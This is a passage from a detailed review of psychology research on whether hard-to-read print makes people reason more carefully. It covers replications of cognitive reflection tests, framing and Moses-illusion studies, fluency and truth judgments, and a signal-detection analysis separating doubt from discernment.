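The Plymouth experiment had 38 students reading each font, though, so a straightforward comparison could have detected only a *d* above about 0.46. One success and four failures among studies of that size would be weak evidence, since experiments that small can easily miss a modest effect. The main reason to believe the failures is *Many Labs 2*, which had about 90 times as many participants as the Plymouth experiment.

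#### Football bets

Meyer and Frederick did reproduce one benefit of hard-to-read print, on a task of betting on American football. A bookmaker's point spread is the margin by which the favourite has to win for a bet on it to pay out. Favourites beat the spread no more often than underdogs do, but most gamblers bet on them anyway. Simmons and Nelson, who first reported that a hard-to-read font weakens this habit, explained the habit by saying that gamblers substitute an easy question, who will win, for the one they should ask, whether the favourite will win by enough.

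During the first 13 weeks of the 2014 season, Meyer and Frederick ran 20 versions of the experiment on Mechanical Turk and collected 12,449 bets. People chose the favourite 61.5 percent of the time when the print was clear and 60.0 percent when it was hard to read. The difference was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.073).

The result depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked whether people would bet on the favourite, hard-to-read print reduced the share who did from 61.4 to 58.8 percent, which is significant on its own (*p* = 0.041). When they asked people to choose between the favourite and the underdog, the share barely changed, from 65.5 to 65.4 percent. A font that made people override their first thought should have helped with both questions. Meyer and colleagues also consider the possibility that more people answer at random when a question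 is hard to read, which would move a figure of 61 percent towards 50. However, their analysis linked part of the effect to slower responses, as Simmons and Nelson would expect.

The font changed at most one or two bets in a hundred. Those bets were no more accurate, because underdogs beat the spread no more often than favourites.

#### Framing

A stronger candidate comes from research on the framing effect, in which people's choices depend on the wording of the options. In the standard example, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody but otherwise saves nobody. Most people prefer the certain programme. If the experimenter says that 400 people will certainly die under that programme, most people prefer the gamble, although the outcomes are the same.

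*A hard-to-read font reduces the framing effect in a large sample* (Korn, Ries and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments on whether a hard-to-read font makes people more consistent. The first two, with 158 and 271 participants and four scenarios each, showed no reliable change. The first also included the bat-and-ball problem, which 26 percent of people solved in each font.

For the third experiment, the researchers registered their prediction in advance and recruited 732 people. In clear print, 68 percent chose the certain option when it was described in terms of lives saved, and 36 percent when it was described in terms of deaths, a gap of 32 points. In hard-to-read print, the figures were 62 and 42 percent, a gap of 20 points. That 12-point reduction would be valuable if it were real.

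The statistical support is weak. The *p*-value was 0.044 on a one-sided test, which tests for a difference only in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.09. Korn and colleagues had good reason to use a one-sided test, since they had registered the direction beforehand. But their Bayes factor for the same data favours, by about 6 to 1, a model in which the font makes no difference to the framing effect. When they pooled the data from the disease scenario across all three experiments, the benefit was no longer significant.

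The researchers suggest that a warning might explain this. In the second experiment, they had told participants that the font might be difficult to read, and the framing gap for the disease scenario was 28 points in hard-to-read print and 8 in easy-to-read print. In a further analysis, the font's effect depended on whether participants had received the warning (*p* = 0.018). The misattribution theory predicts this, but the result isn't good evidence for the theory, because the researchers thought of the comparison after seeing the results and hadn't randomly assigned participants to receive the warning. The experiments also differed in other ways, including their typefaces and participants.

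### Newer tests

Most recent favourable findings concern ratings. *A hard to read font reduces the causality bias* (Díaz-Lago and Matute, 2019) used a task in which people tend to see a causal connection between two unrelated things. Participants who read the material in a hard-to-read font overestimated the connection less. This task at least has a correct answer, that there is no connection, and the font moved people closer to it. But readers who had become more doubtful about everything would also give lower ratings, and they would then underrate a real connection.

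The same ambiguity affects *Disfluency attenuates the reception of pseudoprofound and postmodernist bullshit* (Tracy, Porot and colleagues, 2023). Tracy and colleagues showed people grammatical but meaningless statements, taken from a website that generates them, in either a plain font (Calibri) or an ornate one (Vladimir Script). In four studies, the ornate font lowered people's ratings of such material. The researchers wanted to know whether the font had made readers more analytical, but their measure averaged four ratings, including how understandable the statement was. An ornate font could lower that rating without making readers more analytical.

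Tracy and colleagues accept that the pooled CRT study is good evidence against a benefit for numerical problems, but they argue, correctly, that it leaves open whether a hard-to-read font helps people see through misleading wording. The verbal problems of Sirota and colleagues and the syllogisms in *Many Labs 2* test this more directly, and the font helped with neither.

*Disfluency Increases Reliance on Heuristic Cues in Consumer Choice* (Mohsenin and Munz, 2025) is the largest recent challenge to the 2007 theory. It reports six experiments with large samples and predictions registered in advance. Shoppers relied more on simple cues when the text was hard to read, whereas under the theory they should have relied on them less. Choosing a product differs from solving a puzzle because people can avoid the effort by picking whichever option looks good. But if the finding holds up, a hard-to-read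 font can encourage the shortcuts it was meant to prevent.

Atamer, Gul and Ozkara (2024), in *Continuous Effect of Processing Difficulty in Facilitating Analytical Thinking*, suggest that difficult material makes people more careful but also takes up mental effort they need for reasoning, and that the two effects offset each other. The idea is reasonable, and it would explain why studies disagree. But Meyer and colleagues found no more variation between their CRT samples than chance would produce, so the gain and the loss would have to be almost equal for Yale students, New Haven residents and online workers alike, and in several different fonts.

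## What hard-to-read print does to time, confidence and changes of mind

Hard-to-read print doesn't change scores on the CRT, but that alone doesn't tell us which step of the proposed mechanism fails. Readers might not think harder at all. Or they might think harder and gain nothing, because they can't do the arithmetic or because they spend the time defending an intuitive wrong answer such as 10 cents. The difference matters because a teacher could make a hard-to-read font useful by also showing people what to check, but only if the font makes them reconsider their answers rather than just read more slowly.

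### Three extra seconds

Readers notice when print is hard to read. The Mechanical Turk workers in the pooled study rated the hard-to-read font almost two points harder on a five-point scale, and students in a Yale laboratory gave nearly the same ratings. Before an experiment at the Technion, 20 people judged several fonts. Fourteen said the font the researchers chose was legible with effort, four said it was legible but uncomfortable, and two said it was illegible.

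But these people were rating the font, and the theory needs readers to blame the problem.

Hard-to-read print also slows people down a little. Four of the experiments that Meyer and colleagues pooled recorded response times, and in three of them people took significantly longer over the hard-to-read version. Across all four, with about 5,500 people, the average was 53 seconds with hard-to-read print and 50 with clear print. These are geometric means, which come from averaging the logarithms of the times and converting back, so a few people who leave the page open for a long time don't distort the result. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.003), but it amounts to only one second per problem.

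Slower reading could account for all three extra seconds. The three problems total about 90 words, which an adult reads at an ordinary pace in a little over 20 seconds. A font that slowed reading by 15 percent would add about three seconds.

Changing the font or contrast of a text leads people to judge the material as more difficult. In *If it's hard to read, it changes how long you do it*, Sanchez and Jaeger (2015) propose that this happens because the text takes longer to read. If they are right, a font that adds one second per problem gives people little reason to think that the problem is hard.

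Pupil size is a more direct sign of effort, since pupils tend to widen when people think hard. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Reasoning and Pupil Dilation*, Guevara Pinto (2014) gave people reasoning problems on a screen, in a clear or a hard-to-read font, while an eye-tracker measured their pupils. Neither pupil size nor scores differed between the fonts. Meyer and colleagues, who include Guevara Pinto, count this as evidence that hard-to-read print does not make people reason more deeply.

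The pupil result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Students in the pooled study's eye-tracking experiment, at Georgia Southern University, averaged only 0.37 correct answers out of 3 even in clear print, so few of them may have been reasoning their way past the lures in any font. The clear letters were also large and black, while the hard-to-read ones were small and grey. That probably made the screen slightly brighter in the hard-to-read version, and pupils shrink in brighter light. If deciphering a bad font takes effort, that effort should also have widened the students' pupils. Either the font took very little effort to read or the measurement missed a small change.

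### Answering each problem twice

An experimenter has to separate people's first answer from what follows it to find out whether they spend the extra time reading or thinking. The first two of the seven experiments in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues* (Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues, 2013) did this by asking for a quick answer, a rating of how right it felt, and then an unhurried second answer. *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency in the monitoring* (Thompson, Ackerman and colleagues, 2013), a reply to critics by most of the same researchers, covers the results in more detail.

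The first experiment used conditional arguments in which logic conflicts with belief. For example, if cars speed up whenever they run out of fuel, and this car has run out of fuel, it follows that the car is speeding up, absurd as that is. The second used base-rate problems, which set a stereotype against a statistic. *What makes us think?* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2015) gives the example of a study of 995 nurses and 5 doctors. Paul, a participant picked at random, is well spoken, lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb and invests a lot of time in his career. People tend to say that Paul is a doctor, although nurses outnumbered doctors in the study by 199 to 1.

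Hard-to-read print didn't change how quickly people gave their first answers or how right those answers felt. In the base-rate experiment, people then spent longer reconsidering problems shown in hard-to-read print. They didn't change their answers more often and were no more accurate.

Answer fluency had a much clearer influence. Quick first answers felt more right and people reconsidered them less, equally so in both fonts.

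| Measure | Hard-to-read print | A quick first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of first answer | No difference | |
| Feeling of rightness | No difference | Stronger |
| Time spent reconsidering | Longer with base-rate problems | Shorter |
| Changes of answer | No difference | Fewer |
| Confidence in final answer | No difference | Higher |

The finding on feelings of rightness is the most damaging of these results for the 2007 theory. According to that theory, hard-to-read print makes readers think for longer by lowering their trust in their first answer. These participants sometimes thought for longer, but the print did not lower their trust in their first answers.

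Thompson and colleagues argue that the extra time went into thinking, because slower reading would have delayed the first answers too. But someone in a hurry to answer may skim the problem and read it properly only afterwards, and the slow reading would then be counted as time spent reconsidering. The next two experiments, which used syllogisms, are better evidence, because people still took longer with hard-to-read print after the researchers adjusted for reading time. So the print probably does produce a little extra thought, although people can also reread a syllogism while they work on it.

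What they do with that thought is less clear. Thompson and colleagues speculate that the print creates a general unease, too faint to show up in the ratings, and that most people respond by looking for reasons why their first answer was right. This would explain why they took longer without changing their answers or losing confidence, but rereading or staring at the page would also explain it. Researchers could test these explanations by having people think aloud, or write down their reasons, in both fonts.

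### The dispute over accuracy

Alter, Oppenheimer and Epley (2013), in *Disfluency prompts analytic thinking*, replied that these results supported their theory, because people had thought for longer about hard-to-read problems, as it predicts. They called accuracy a "contingent outcome" of deeper processing, since whether longer thought leads to the right answer depends on other things, and accused Thompson and colleagues of mistaking accuracy for a measure of that processing.

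Thompson and colleagues deny making that mistake. They agree that accuracy is a poor guide to how someone reasoned, because people sometimes reach the right answer by intuition, and say they also measured response times and changes of answer for that reason.

Alter and colleagues are right that thinking harder about a problem doesn't guarantee solving it. But in the same paper they describe their 2007 experiments as showing more analytical thinking "as measured by accuracy on several reasoning tasks". Since they use accuracy as a measure of analytical thinking, unchanged scores have to count against the theory.

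Successful and failed experiments don't have to count equally, however. Suppose a font that deepened people's thinking would noticeably raise scores in half of all experiments, while a font that did nothing would seem to raise them in one out of 20. A rise would then be ten times as likely if the font deepened thinking as if it did nothing. The absence of a rise would be only about twice as likely if the font did nothing (95 percent against 50). With these made-up numbers, a single failure is weak evidence that the font does nothing, but several failures together are stronger evidence.

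The theory makes predictions about more than accuracy. Hard-to-read print should also make people less sure of their first answers and more likely to change them. In Thompson and colleagues' experiments, it did neither. The font should also help with problems on which extra thought demonstrably helps, but it didn't help with the verbal riddles that Sirota and colleagues used, although an instruction to reflect did. The only prediction that has held up is that people take longer, which they would do with a hard-to-read font even if the theory were false.

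#### Whether the problems were too hard

Alter and colleagues also objected that the problems were too difficult for Thompson's participants. They thought students at Harvard and Princeton could benefit from thinking longer about such problems, but less select groups would fail however long they tried.

Thompson and colleagues gave three answers. First, their Technion students solved about two-thirds of the CRT, roughly as many as the Princeton students, and the font still didn't help most of them. Second, their participants scored 61 and 71 percent, well above chance, on syllogisms like those in the 2007 paper. Alter and colleagues had based their comparison on the conditional arguments instead, on which people scored at about chance. Third, Thompson and colleagues argued that low scores on the conditional arguments and the CRT did not show that people lacked the necessary skills. Ordinary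 students do better than chance on conditional arguments without misleading content, and the mathematics of the CRT is elementary. The difficulty is in noticing that the first answer is wrong.

The first two answers are convincing, but the third goes too far. Most people still couldn't solve all three problems after Meyer and colleagues told them that the lures were wrong. Noticing the mistake was not enough, so Alter and colleagues could fairly say that no font would have given those people a perfect score.

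#### Whether hard-to-read print lowers confidence

Thompson and colleagues asked people who had answered the problems how confident they were, and found no loss of confidence when the material was disfluent. They say that Alter and colleagues claimed in 2007 to have shown that disfluency makes people less confident. The confidence ratings in the 2007 paper came from separate groups, not from the people who solved the problems. These groups either did a task that involved no reasoning or looked at the problems under instructions not to solve them, and they expected to do worse when the material was disfluent.

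Both results could be correct. People who have only looked at a badly printed page have little to judge by except its appearance, but once they think of 10 cents, they have an answer that feels right.

The newer result doesn't rule out a slight drop in confidence from hard-to-read print. In the University of Saskatchewan experiment, 164 students took the CRT and rated their confidence, so only a drop of about 0.3 standard deviations or more could have reached statistical significance. At the Technion, about half of the 150 students gave ratings, so the drop would have had to be nearly half a standard deviation.

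Asking about confidence may also change how people respond to the print. Sidi, Ophir and Ackerman (2016), in *Generalizing screen inferiority*, gave people the CRT on paper or on a screen. When they also asked for confidence ratings, the hard-to-read font raised scores on the screen and lowered them on paper. Earlier research had suggested that people put in less effort on a screen, so perhaps a font that makes them try harder helps more there. But the Saskatchewan students also worked on a computer and rated their confidence, and they averaged 0.94 correct answers with the hard-to-read font and 1.15 with the clear one. That difference could easily be chance, but it is the opposite of what this explanation would lead us to expect.

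#### Whether the two kinds of fluency are separate

The last disagreement was about the theory. Alter and colleagues hold that perceptual fluency is one element of answer fluency, so an answer should come to mind more easily when the problem is in clear print. Thompson and colleagues reply that an answer comes to mind quickly because it is familiar, believable or habitual, and that none of this depends on the font.

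Thompson and colleagues have the better evidence here, because people gave their first answers equally quickly in both fonts. This also supports the worry that faint print doesn't make the intuitive wrong answer any less tempting.

### Whether only able people benefit

In their last two experiments, both with the CRT, Thompson and colleagues did find that hard-to-read print improved accuracy, but only among participants with high cognitive ability. They measured ability with entrance-test scores at the Technion and estimates of IQ at Saskatchewan. Since the 2007 participants had come from elite universities, this seemed to reconcile the two sets of results, and Alter and colleagues took up the idea. The idea is plausible because hard-to-read print could help people notice a mistake without helping them correct it.

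Among other tests, Meyer and colleagues checked whether hard-to-read print helps elite students. In four experiments with about 620 Yale undergraduates, those who read clear print scored slightly higher.

They then looked for a benefit among the most able people in broader samples. About 5,100 people, nearly all from Mechanical Turk, completed six items from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a standard test of general intelligence. Each item is a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing, and the person picks the pattern that completes it. The easiest item was solved by 79 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers and the hardest by only 16 percent, so the test could distinguish very able people from competent ones. Hard-to-read print did not raise CRT scores at any level of performance on this test.

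The result was much the same for scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Among the roughly 1,250 people who reported a score, each extra 100 points was associated with an increase of about 0.03 problems in the benefit from hard-to-read print, an increase indistinguishable from zero.

The idea still has some support only at the Technion. Meyer and colleagues combined Thompson's sample with another from the same university and found that an extra 100 points on the Israeli entrance test, about one standard deviation, was associated with an additional benefit of about half a problem. That would be a large effect, but with only about 235 students the estimate is very uncertain (*p* = 0.14), and part of the data came from the experiment that first suggested the idea.

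Another test does not require measuring ability. If hard-to-read print helped only able people, it would make scores more spread out, increasing their variance (the square of the standard deviation). Across all 17 experiments, the variance was 1.45 with clear print and 1.44 with hard-to-read print.

The most direct test is limited to the 2,145 people who had all three problems right after Meyer and colleagues told them that the lures were wrong. These people could evidently solve the problems, yet they had given nearly 1,200 wrong answers before the hint. If a hard-to-read font makes people check their answers, it should prevent these mistakes. But their scores before the hint were almost identical in the two fonts.

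| Group | Clear print | Hard-to-read print |
|---|---|---|
| Yale undergraduates, four experiments | 2.16 | 2.09 |
| People who solved all three problems after the hint | 2.46 | 2.45 |
| The same, excluding anyone who had seen the problems before | 2.27 | 2.22 |

Some of these people may have found the answer only because the hint ruled out the lure and led them to try something else, so the group isn't a perfect sample of people who would have succeeded by checking. But it is large, and it is a much closer match than a group chosen by university or IQ.

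The three-second slowdown came entirely from the people with the highest scores on Raven's matrices, and everyone else took about as long in either font. Meyer and colleagues say they are unsure how to interpret this. A defender of the theory could say that able people respond to difficulty by thinking, as Thompson and colleagues' results suggested. A more mundane explanation is that people who do well on tests read every word while others pick out the numbers, and a bad font slows only those who read the words. In either case, the high scorers did not get more answers right by taking longer.

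### Whether hard reading gets in the way

On Atamer and colleagues' account, hard reading uses up effort that people need for reasoning. This would explain the missing benefit without appealing to ability. That effort draws on working memory, the limited capacity to hold information in mind and use it. Checking whether a 10-cent ball is consistent with the price of the bat takes working memory, and making out faint letters might too.

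There is some evidence that the bat-and-ball problem requires working memory. Johnson, Tubau and De Neys (2014), in *The unbearable burden of executive load on cognitive reflection*, gave 183 students in Barcelona either a problem of this kind or a control version without a trap. In one control version, a magazine and a banana cost $2.90 together and the magazine costs $2, so the intuitive answer, 90 cents, is correct. Some students also saw a pattern of dots for just under a second before the problem and had to reproduce it afterwards. The pattern was either three dots in a column, which are easy to remember, or four scattered dots, which are harder.

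| Memory task | Correct on the bat-and-ball type | Correct on the control version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% (6 of 26) | 97% |
| Three dots in a column | 16% (6 of 37) | 100% |
| Four scattered dots | 3% (1 of 30) | 100% |

Students did no worse on the control version, so they could evidently still read and subtract with the dots in mind. They were not guessing either, because more than 90 percent of the wrong answers to the bat-and-ball type were the lure, whatever the memory task. But the trend rests on 13 correct answers in all and only just reached significance (*p* = 0.039), and De Neys noted in a later review that similar experiments have not replicated well. Johnson and colleagues also could not tell whether the dots had stopped students from noticing the mistake, resisting the lure or working out the right answer.

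Faint print may not interfere with the bat-and-ball problem, even if memorising dots does. The closest evidence comes from studies of learning. In two experiments, Beege and Mengelkamp (2025) found that an illegible font increased extraneous load, the mental effort of coping with the presentation instead of the content. It did not improve people's monitoring of their own learning, although the usual explanation of disfluency predicts that it would. The font did help people learn material whose parts they could take in separately, perhaps because such material left them spare mental capacity.

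Atamer and colleagues tried to separate the extra care from the extra load by putting the difficult print in a passage read before the test. Ninety people read about the dwarf planet Eris in easy or difficult print, then took a five-question CRT in clear print. Those who had read the difficult print did better. This is the most interesting evidence for the account, because the difficult reading was over before the reasoning began. But with about 45 people in each group, only a *d* above roughly 0.4 could have reached significance, so the result is open to the same doubts as the Princeton one. It needs a large replication before anyone relies on it.

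Meyer and colleagues' data also fit the account poorly. People with less working memory tend to score lower on tests like Raven's, and a font that uses up working memory should hurt them most. Low scorers should therefore have done worse with hard-to-read print, and high scorers should have done as well or better. But the font made no difference at any score level.

### What makes people start to deliberate

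If a feeling of difficulty doesn't start people reasoning, a conflict between their intuitions may, as in the three-stage model that Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler proposed in 2015. In the first stage, a problem brings one or more answers to mind automatically. Paul's house and career suggest that he is a doctor, and the figure of 995 nurses suggests, less vividly, that he is a nurse. In the second stage, the person may notice that these answers conflict. If so, they begin to deliberate, which is the third stage.

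A person who deliberates may then override the first answer, which Pennycook and colleagues call decoupling, or look for reasons to keep it, which they call rationalisation. People can therefore go wrong by never noticing a conflict, or by noticing one and rationalising a wrong first answer.

Earlier experiments that Pennycook and colleagues describe support this distinction. People take longer over a problem like Paul's than over one where the stereotype and the numbers agree, even when they end up answering "doctor". They also show more activity in a part of the brain associated with detecting conflict. Evidently people can register that something is wrong, spend time on it and still give the tempting answer. That makes Thompson and colleagues' suggestion about hard-to-read print more plausible, since people often take extra time without changing their answers in other circumstances too.

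Something similar seems to happen with the bat-and-ball problem. Johnson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who answered 10 cents were less confident than people who answered a version without a trap. They had some sense that the answer was doubtful, but not enough to correct it.

De Neys developed the idea in his 2023 review, where he treats conflict as a matter of degree. In his model, intuitive answers come to mind with different strengths. If one is much stronger than the others, the person feels certain and gives it. If two are about equally strong, the person feels uncertain. They start to deliberate when the uncertainty passes a threshold and stop when it falls again. The model avoids a problem he raised for older theories, which is that people would need to have reasoned already to have a reason to start.

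The font has little role in either model. Faint print doesn't suggest a different answer to the bat-and-ball problem or make the correct answer, 5 cents, more appealing, so it creates no conflict for the reader to notice. It could still matter if the strain of reading made people less certain, but Thompson and colleagues found that first answers felt no less right in hard-to-read print.

Unlike someone solving the bat-and-ball problem alone, the judge of a debate gets a second answer, and reasons for it, from the opposing debater. If these models are right, reading both sides already gives the judge what they need to start deliberating, and making the transcript harder to read wouldn't add to it. The judge could still go wrong at the third stage, by noticing the disagreement and then spending the time on reasons to keep the answer that first seemed right.

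## What ease of reading does to belief, persuasion and memory

Hard-to-read print could influence a debate judge without making them think more carefully. According to an older line of research, people take ease of reading as a sign that a statement is true or that its author is competent. On this view, someone who struggles to read a faint sentence believes it a little less.

The two ideas make different predictions, but both start from the same feeling of difficulty, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. If difficulty makes people analyse, hard-to-read print should help them tell true claims from false ones. If people merely treat ease as a sign of truth, hard-to-read print should make them more doubtful of true and false claims alike.

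### Ease as a sign of truth

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to see against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to see. Half of the statements were about obscure cities, so students must often have been guessing. They judged the less visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the more visible ones true more often than that. Reber and Schwarz concluded that ease of reading affects belief even when people have not seen the statement before.

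Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, explain this by familiarity. Familiar things are easier to process, so people assume that whatever is easy to process is familiar. If a statement seems familiar, they infer that they have probably heard it before, which suggests that other people believe it. Rhyme, like colour, can prompt these inferences. In one experiment they describe, people were more willing to accept that "woes unite foes" than that "woes unite enemies", although the two mean the same. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, applies the idea to the old intuition that a beautiful theory is likely to be true. He thinks the intuition appeals to people because judgments of beauty and of truth both depend on ease of processing.

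Oppenheimer, one of the researchers behind the 2007 experiments, also found in *Consequences of erudite vernacular utilized irrespective of necessity* (2006) that people judged an author less intelligent when the font was hard to read. When the difficulty had an obvious cause that was not the author's fault, they overcorrected and judged the author more favourably. Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, list other things that affect how easily people take in a message, including handwriting, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

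Higher print contrast increases belief in a statement only slightly, if at all. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) put the effect at a *d* of 0.13 in the 1999 experiment and cite 0.12 from a later one. Repeating a statement increases belief in it much more, with an average *d* of 0.49 in a meta-analysis of 70 studies.

*Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) reviews research on the idea that text contrast matters more when it changes unexpectedly. In a 2008 experiment by Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke, a clear statement seemed especially likely to be true when it followed several faint ones, supposedly because readers noticed the sudden ease and attributed it to the statement.

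Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, could not reproduce this in two online studies, one of which they had registered in advance. They varied how many faint or clear statements people read before the contrast changed. People read the clear statements faster but were no more likely to believe them, whether or not the change was sudden. After combining their results with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect may be less robust than researchers had thought.

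Even if people do treat ease as a sign of truth, that connection can change. Unkelbach argued in *Reversing the Truth Effect* (2007) that people learn it from experience, because true statements tend to be easier to process than false ones. He trained people on statements that colour contrast made easy or hard to read, with the easy ones mostly false. People then began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood, even when statements were easy because they had seen them before. Silva and colleagues later found the association harder to reverse when the training used repetition instead of contrast. This is another reason to think that repetition affects belief more than the legibility of print does.

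### Why more doubt is not better judgment

Suppose a reader accepts 70 percent of true claims and 50 percent of false ones in clear print, but 60 percent and 40 percent in hard-to-read print. The harder print has made the reader less likely to accept any claim, but no better at telling true claims from false ones. An experimenter who tested only false claims would miss this, and would report that the harder print cut errors from 50 to 40 percent and made people more critical.

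Signal detection theory separates these two things. It assumes that each claim seems plausible to the reader to some degree, and that true claims seem more plausible on average, although the two groups overlap. The reader accepts any claim whose plausibility exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the difference in average plausibility between true and false claims, measured in standard deviations. A reader can raise the threshold, and so accept fewer claims of both kinds, without becoming more sensitive.

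If plausibility follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of claim, then

*d′* = *z*(share of true claims accepted) − *z*(share of false claims accepted).

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, positive for larger shares and negative for smaller ones. *d′* is 0.524 − 0 = 0.52 for the reader of clear text and 0.253 − (−0.253) = 0.51 for the reader of hard-to-read text. The threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, is −0.26 for the first reader and 0 for the second, a rise of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

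| Reader | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | *d′* | Correct judgments, if half the claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With clear text | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | 60% |
| More doubtful | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 60% |
| Better at telling them apart | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | 65% |

A higher threshold helps when most claims are false. If eight claims in ten are false, the more doubtful reader judges 60 percent of them correctly, compared with 54 percent for the reader of clear text. If eight in ten are true, the doubtful reader still gets 60 percent right, but the reader of clear text gets 66 percent. The value of extra doubt therefore depends on the share of claims that are false, and an experimenter can make almost any source of doubt look useful by including only false claims.

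On each of the CRT's three problems, the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Extra doubt about first answers should therefore raise CRT scores, at least among people who can do the arithmetic, even if it would do as much harm as good on other tasks. This makes the lack of any gain in the pooled data more informative.

Researchers can tell whether a font improves judgment only if they include problems on which the first answer that comes to mind is right, as Trippas and colleagues did in their syllogism experiment.

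### The Moses problem

In their experiments on the Moses illusion, Song and Schwarz also included a question with no trap, and the answers to it change how the results should be interpreted. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although they know that Noah built the Ark. The usual explanation is that readers check a question only loosely against what they know. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God that involved water, so readers miss the wrong name. They notice the error at once if the question mentions Nixon instead.

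In the first experiment, 32 undergraduates answered two questions, either in black Arial or in grey Brush Script, a typeface that imitates handwriting. The first question was which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. The second was the one about Moses. The instructions warned that some questions might have no correct answer if taken literally, and told students to write "can't say" for those. In the second experiment, with 60 undergraduates, the trick question asked what had swallowed Joshua in the biblical story. (It was Jonah.)

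| Response | Clear print | Hard-to-read print |
|---|---|---|
| Moses: fell for it and said "two" | 15 of 17 | 8 of 15 |
| Moses: noticed and said "can't say" | 1 of 17 | 6 of 15 |
| Switzerland, first experiment: correct | 15 of 17 | 8 of 15 |
| Joshua: fell for it and said "whale" or "fish" | 14 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Joshua: noticed and said "can't say" | 7 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Switzerland, second experiment: correct | 19 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

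The hard-to-read font made people much less likely to fall for the trick questions, but also less likely to name Switzerland, the right answer to the other question. In the first experiment, the share who gave the obvious answer fell from 88 to 53 percent on both questions, so by that measure the font made students no better at telling a trick question from an ordinary one. Across both questions, they got 47 percent right in either font. In the second experiment, they got 26 of 60 answers right with clear print and 27 of 60 with hard-to-read print. The hard-to-read print may have helped them tell the questions apart in that experiment, because the obvious answer declined more on the Joshua question than on the Swiss one, but the numbers are too small to rely on.

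Song and Schwarz acknowledge this and argue that difficulty makes people rely less on whatever comes to mind first, which helps when that first thought is wrong and hurts when it is right. They also use the Swiss question to answer the objection that a hard-to-read font helps only by making people read more attentively. If that were so, the font would not have made them worse at an ordinary question. This is a good argument against the attention explanation, but the result also counts against using such a font to improve anyone's judgment.

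The evidence for either effect is weak. An exact test, which suits groups this small better than the paper's approximation, gives a *p*-value of about 0.05 for the drop from 15 of 17 to 8 of 15. If one more student with hard-to-read print had fallen for the Moses question, the result would not have been significant.

Meyer and Frederick tried the Moses question on 539 people waiting to watch the Fourth of July fireworks in Boston in 2012. Meyer and colleagues report that 69 percent of those with clear print answered "two", compared with 66 percent of those with hard-to-read print (*p* = 0.43). About one person in six answered "zero", which is a defensible reply, and the font made no difference to that either. Calculated from these figures, the 95 percent interval for the effect of hard-to-read print runs from about 11 points fewer "two" answers to 5 points more, which rules out anything like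 the original drop of 35 points.

However, Meyer and Frederick did not warn people that some questions might be malformed. A defender of the original result could say that a strange font matters only to readers who know there may be a trap. The best evidence for this reply comes from *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions* (Allen, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), in which four students at the University of California, San Diego, kept the warning and put it in bold. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 52 people online. After they excluded one person who did not know the story, 92 percent of those who saw the clear font said "two" (23 of 25), compared with 69 percent of those who saw the hard-to-read one (18 of 26).

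Allen and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.04, but an exact test gives about 0.07. Their study was a class project and was not peer reviewed. It also leaves out the most important analysis, a comparison of the answers to their question about Switzerland. They point out that the font may give away the purpose of the experiment. Someone who has just read a warning about trick questions, and then sees one in Brush Script, could reasonably take the font as a hint. If so, the font would lose its effect once people were used to it. A study with a few hundred people, the warning, and a dozen or so questions of each kind would be enough to find out whether the font improves discrimination or just makes people hesitate.

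### Arguments against one's own side

Hard-to-read fonts might also help people be fair to views they dislike. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and give more weight to evidence for what one already believes. Hernandez's (2013) master's thesis at the University of Illinois, *Disfluency disrupts the confirmation bias*, reports two studies in which people supported their own side less strongly after reading counter-arguments in a hard-to-read font. He and his supervisor, Jesse Preston, published the research as a journal article the same year.

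In one study, liberals and conservatives who read an argument about capital punishment in a clear font disagreed much more sharply than those who read it in a difficult one. In the other, a mock trial, participants read either praise or criticism of the defendant and then a summary of rather weak evidence against him. With clear print, those who had read the criticism were much more likely to convict. Hard-to-read print narrowed the gap, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Difficult-to-read font reduces political polarity, study finds*. People with a good impression of the defendant convicted him more often than with clear print, and people with a bad impression did so less often.

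This pattern differs from the one in the truth ratings. If the difficult summary had made everyone more doubtful of the prosecution's evidence, convictions would have fallen in both groups, but they rose in one. People also don't seem to have skipped the summary, because then they would have relied only on their first impressions and the groups should have stayed far apart.

Random answers could also produce this pattern. Suppose that 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other would convict. If a third of each group found the text too tiresome and answered as if tossing a coin, the rates would become 70 and 30 percent, and the groups would look more moderate without anyone having reconsidered. Meyer and colleagues raised the same possibility about their football bets. Hernandez and Preston have some evidence against it, reporting in the journal article that the font no longer reduced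 the bias when people had a second task to keep in mind. This is consistent with the effect depending on careful thought. If the effect came from guessing, the second task should have strengthened it by making people more inclined to give up.

Preston thinks readers engaged more critically with both sides. The studies cannot confirm this, because neither the argument about capital punishment nor the mock trial had a right answer to check people's opinions against. Moving towards the middle is an improvement only for people who started out wrong. If the defendant was guilty, the font caused people with a bad impression of him to make more mistakes. The 2007 persuasion experiment has the same weakness.

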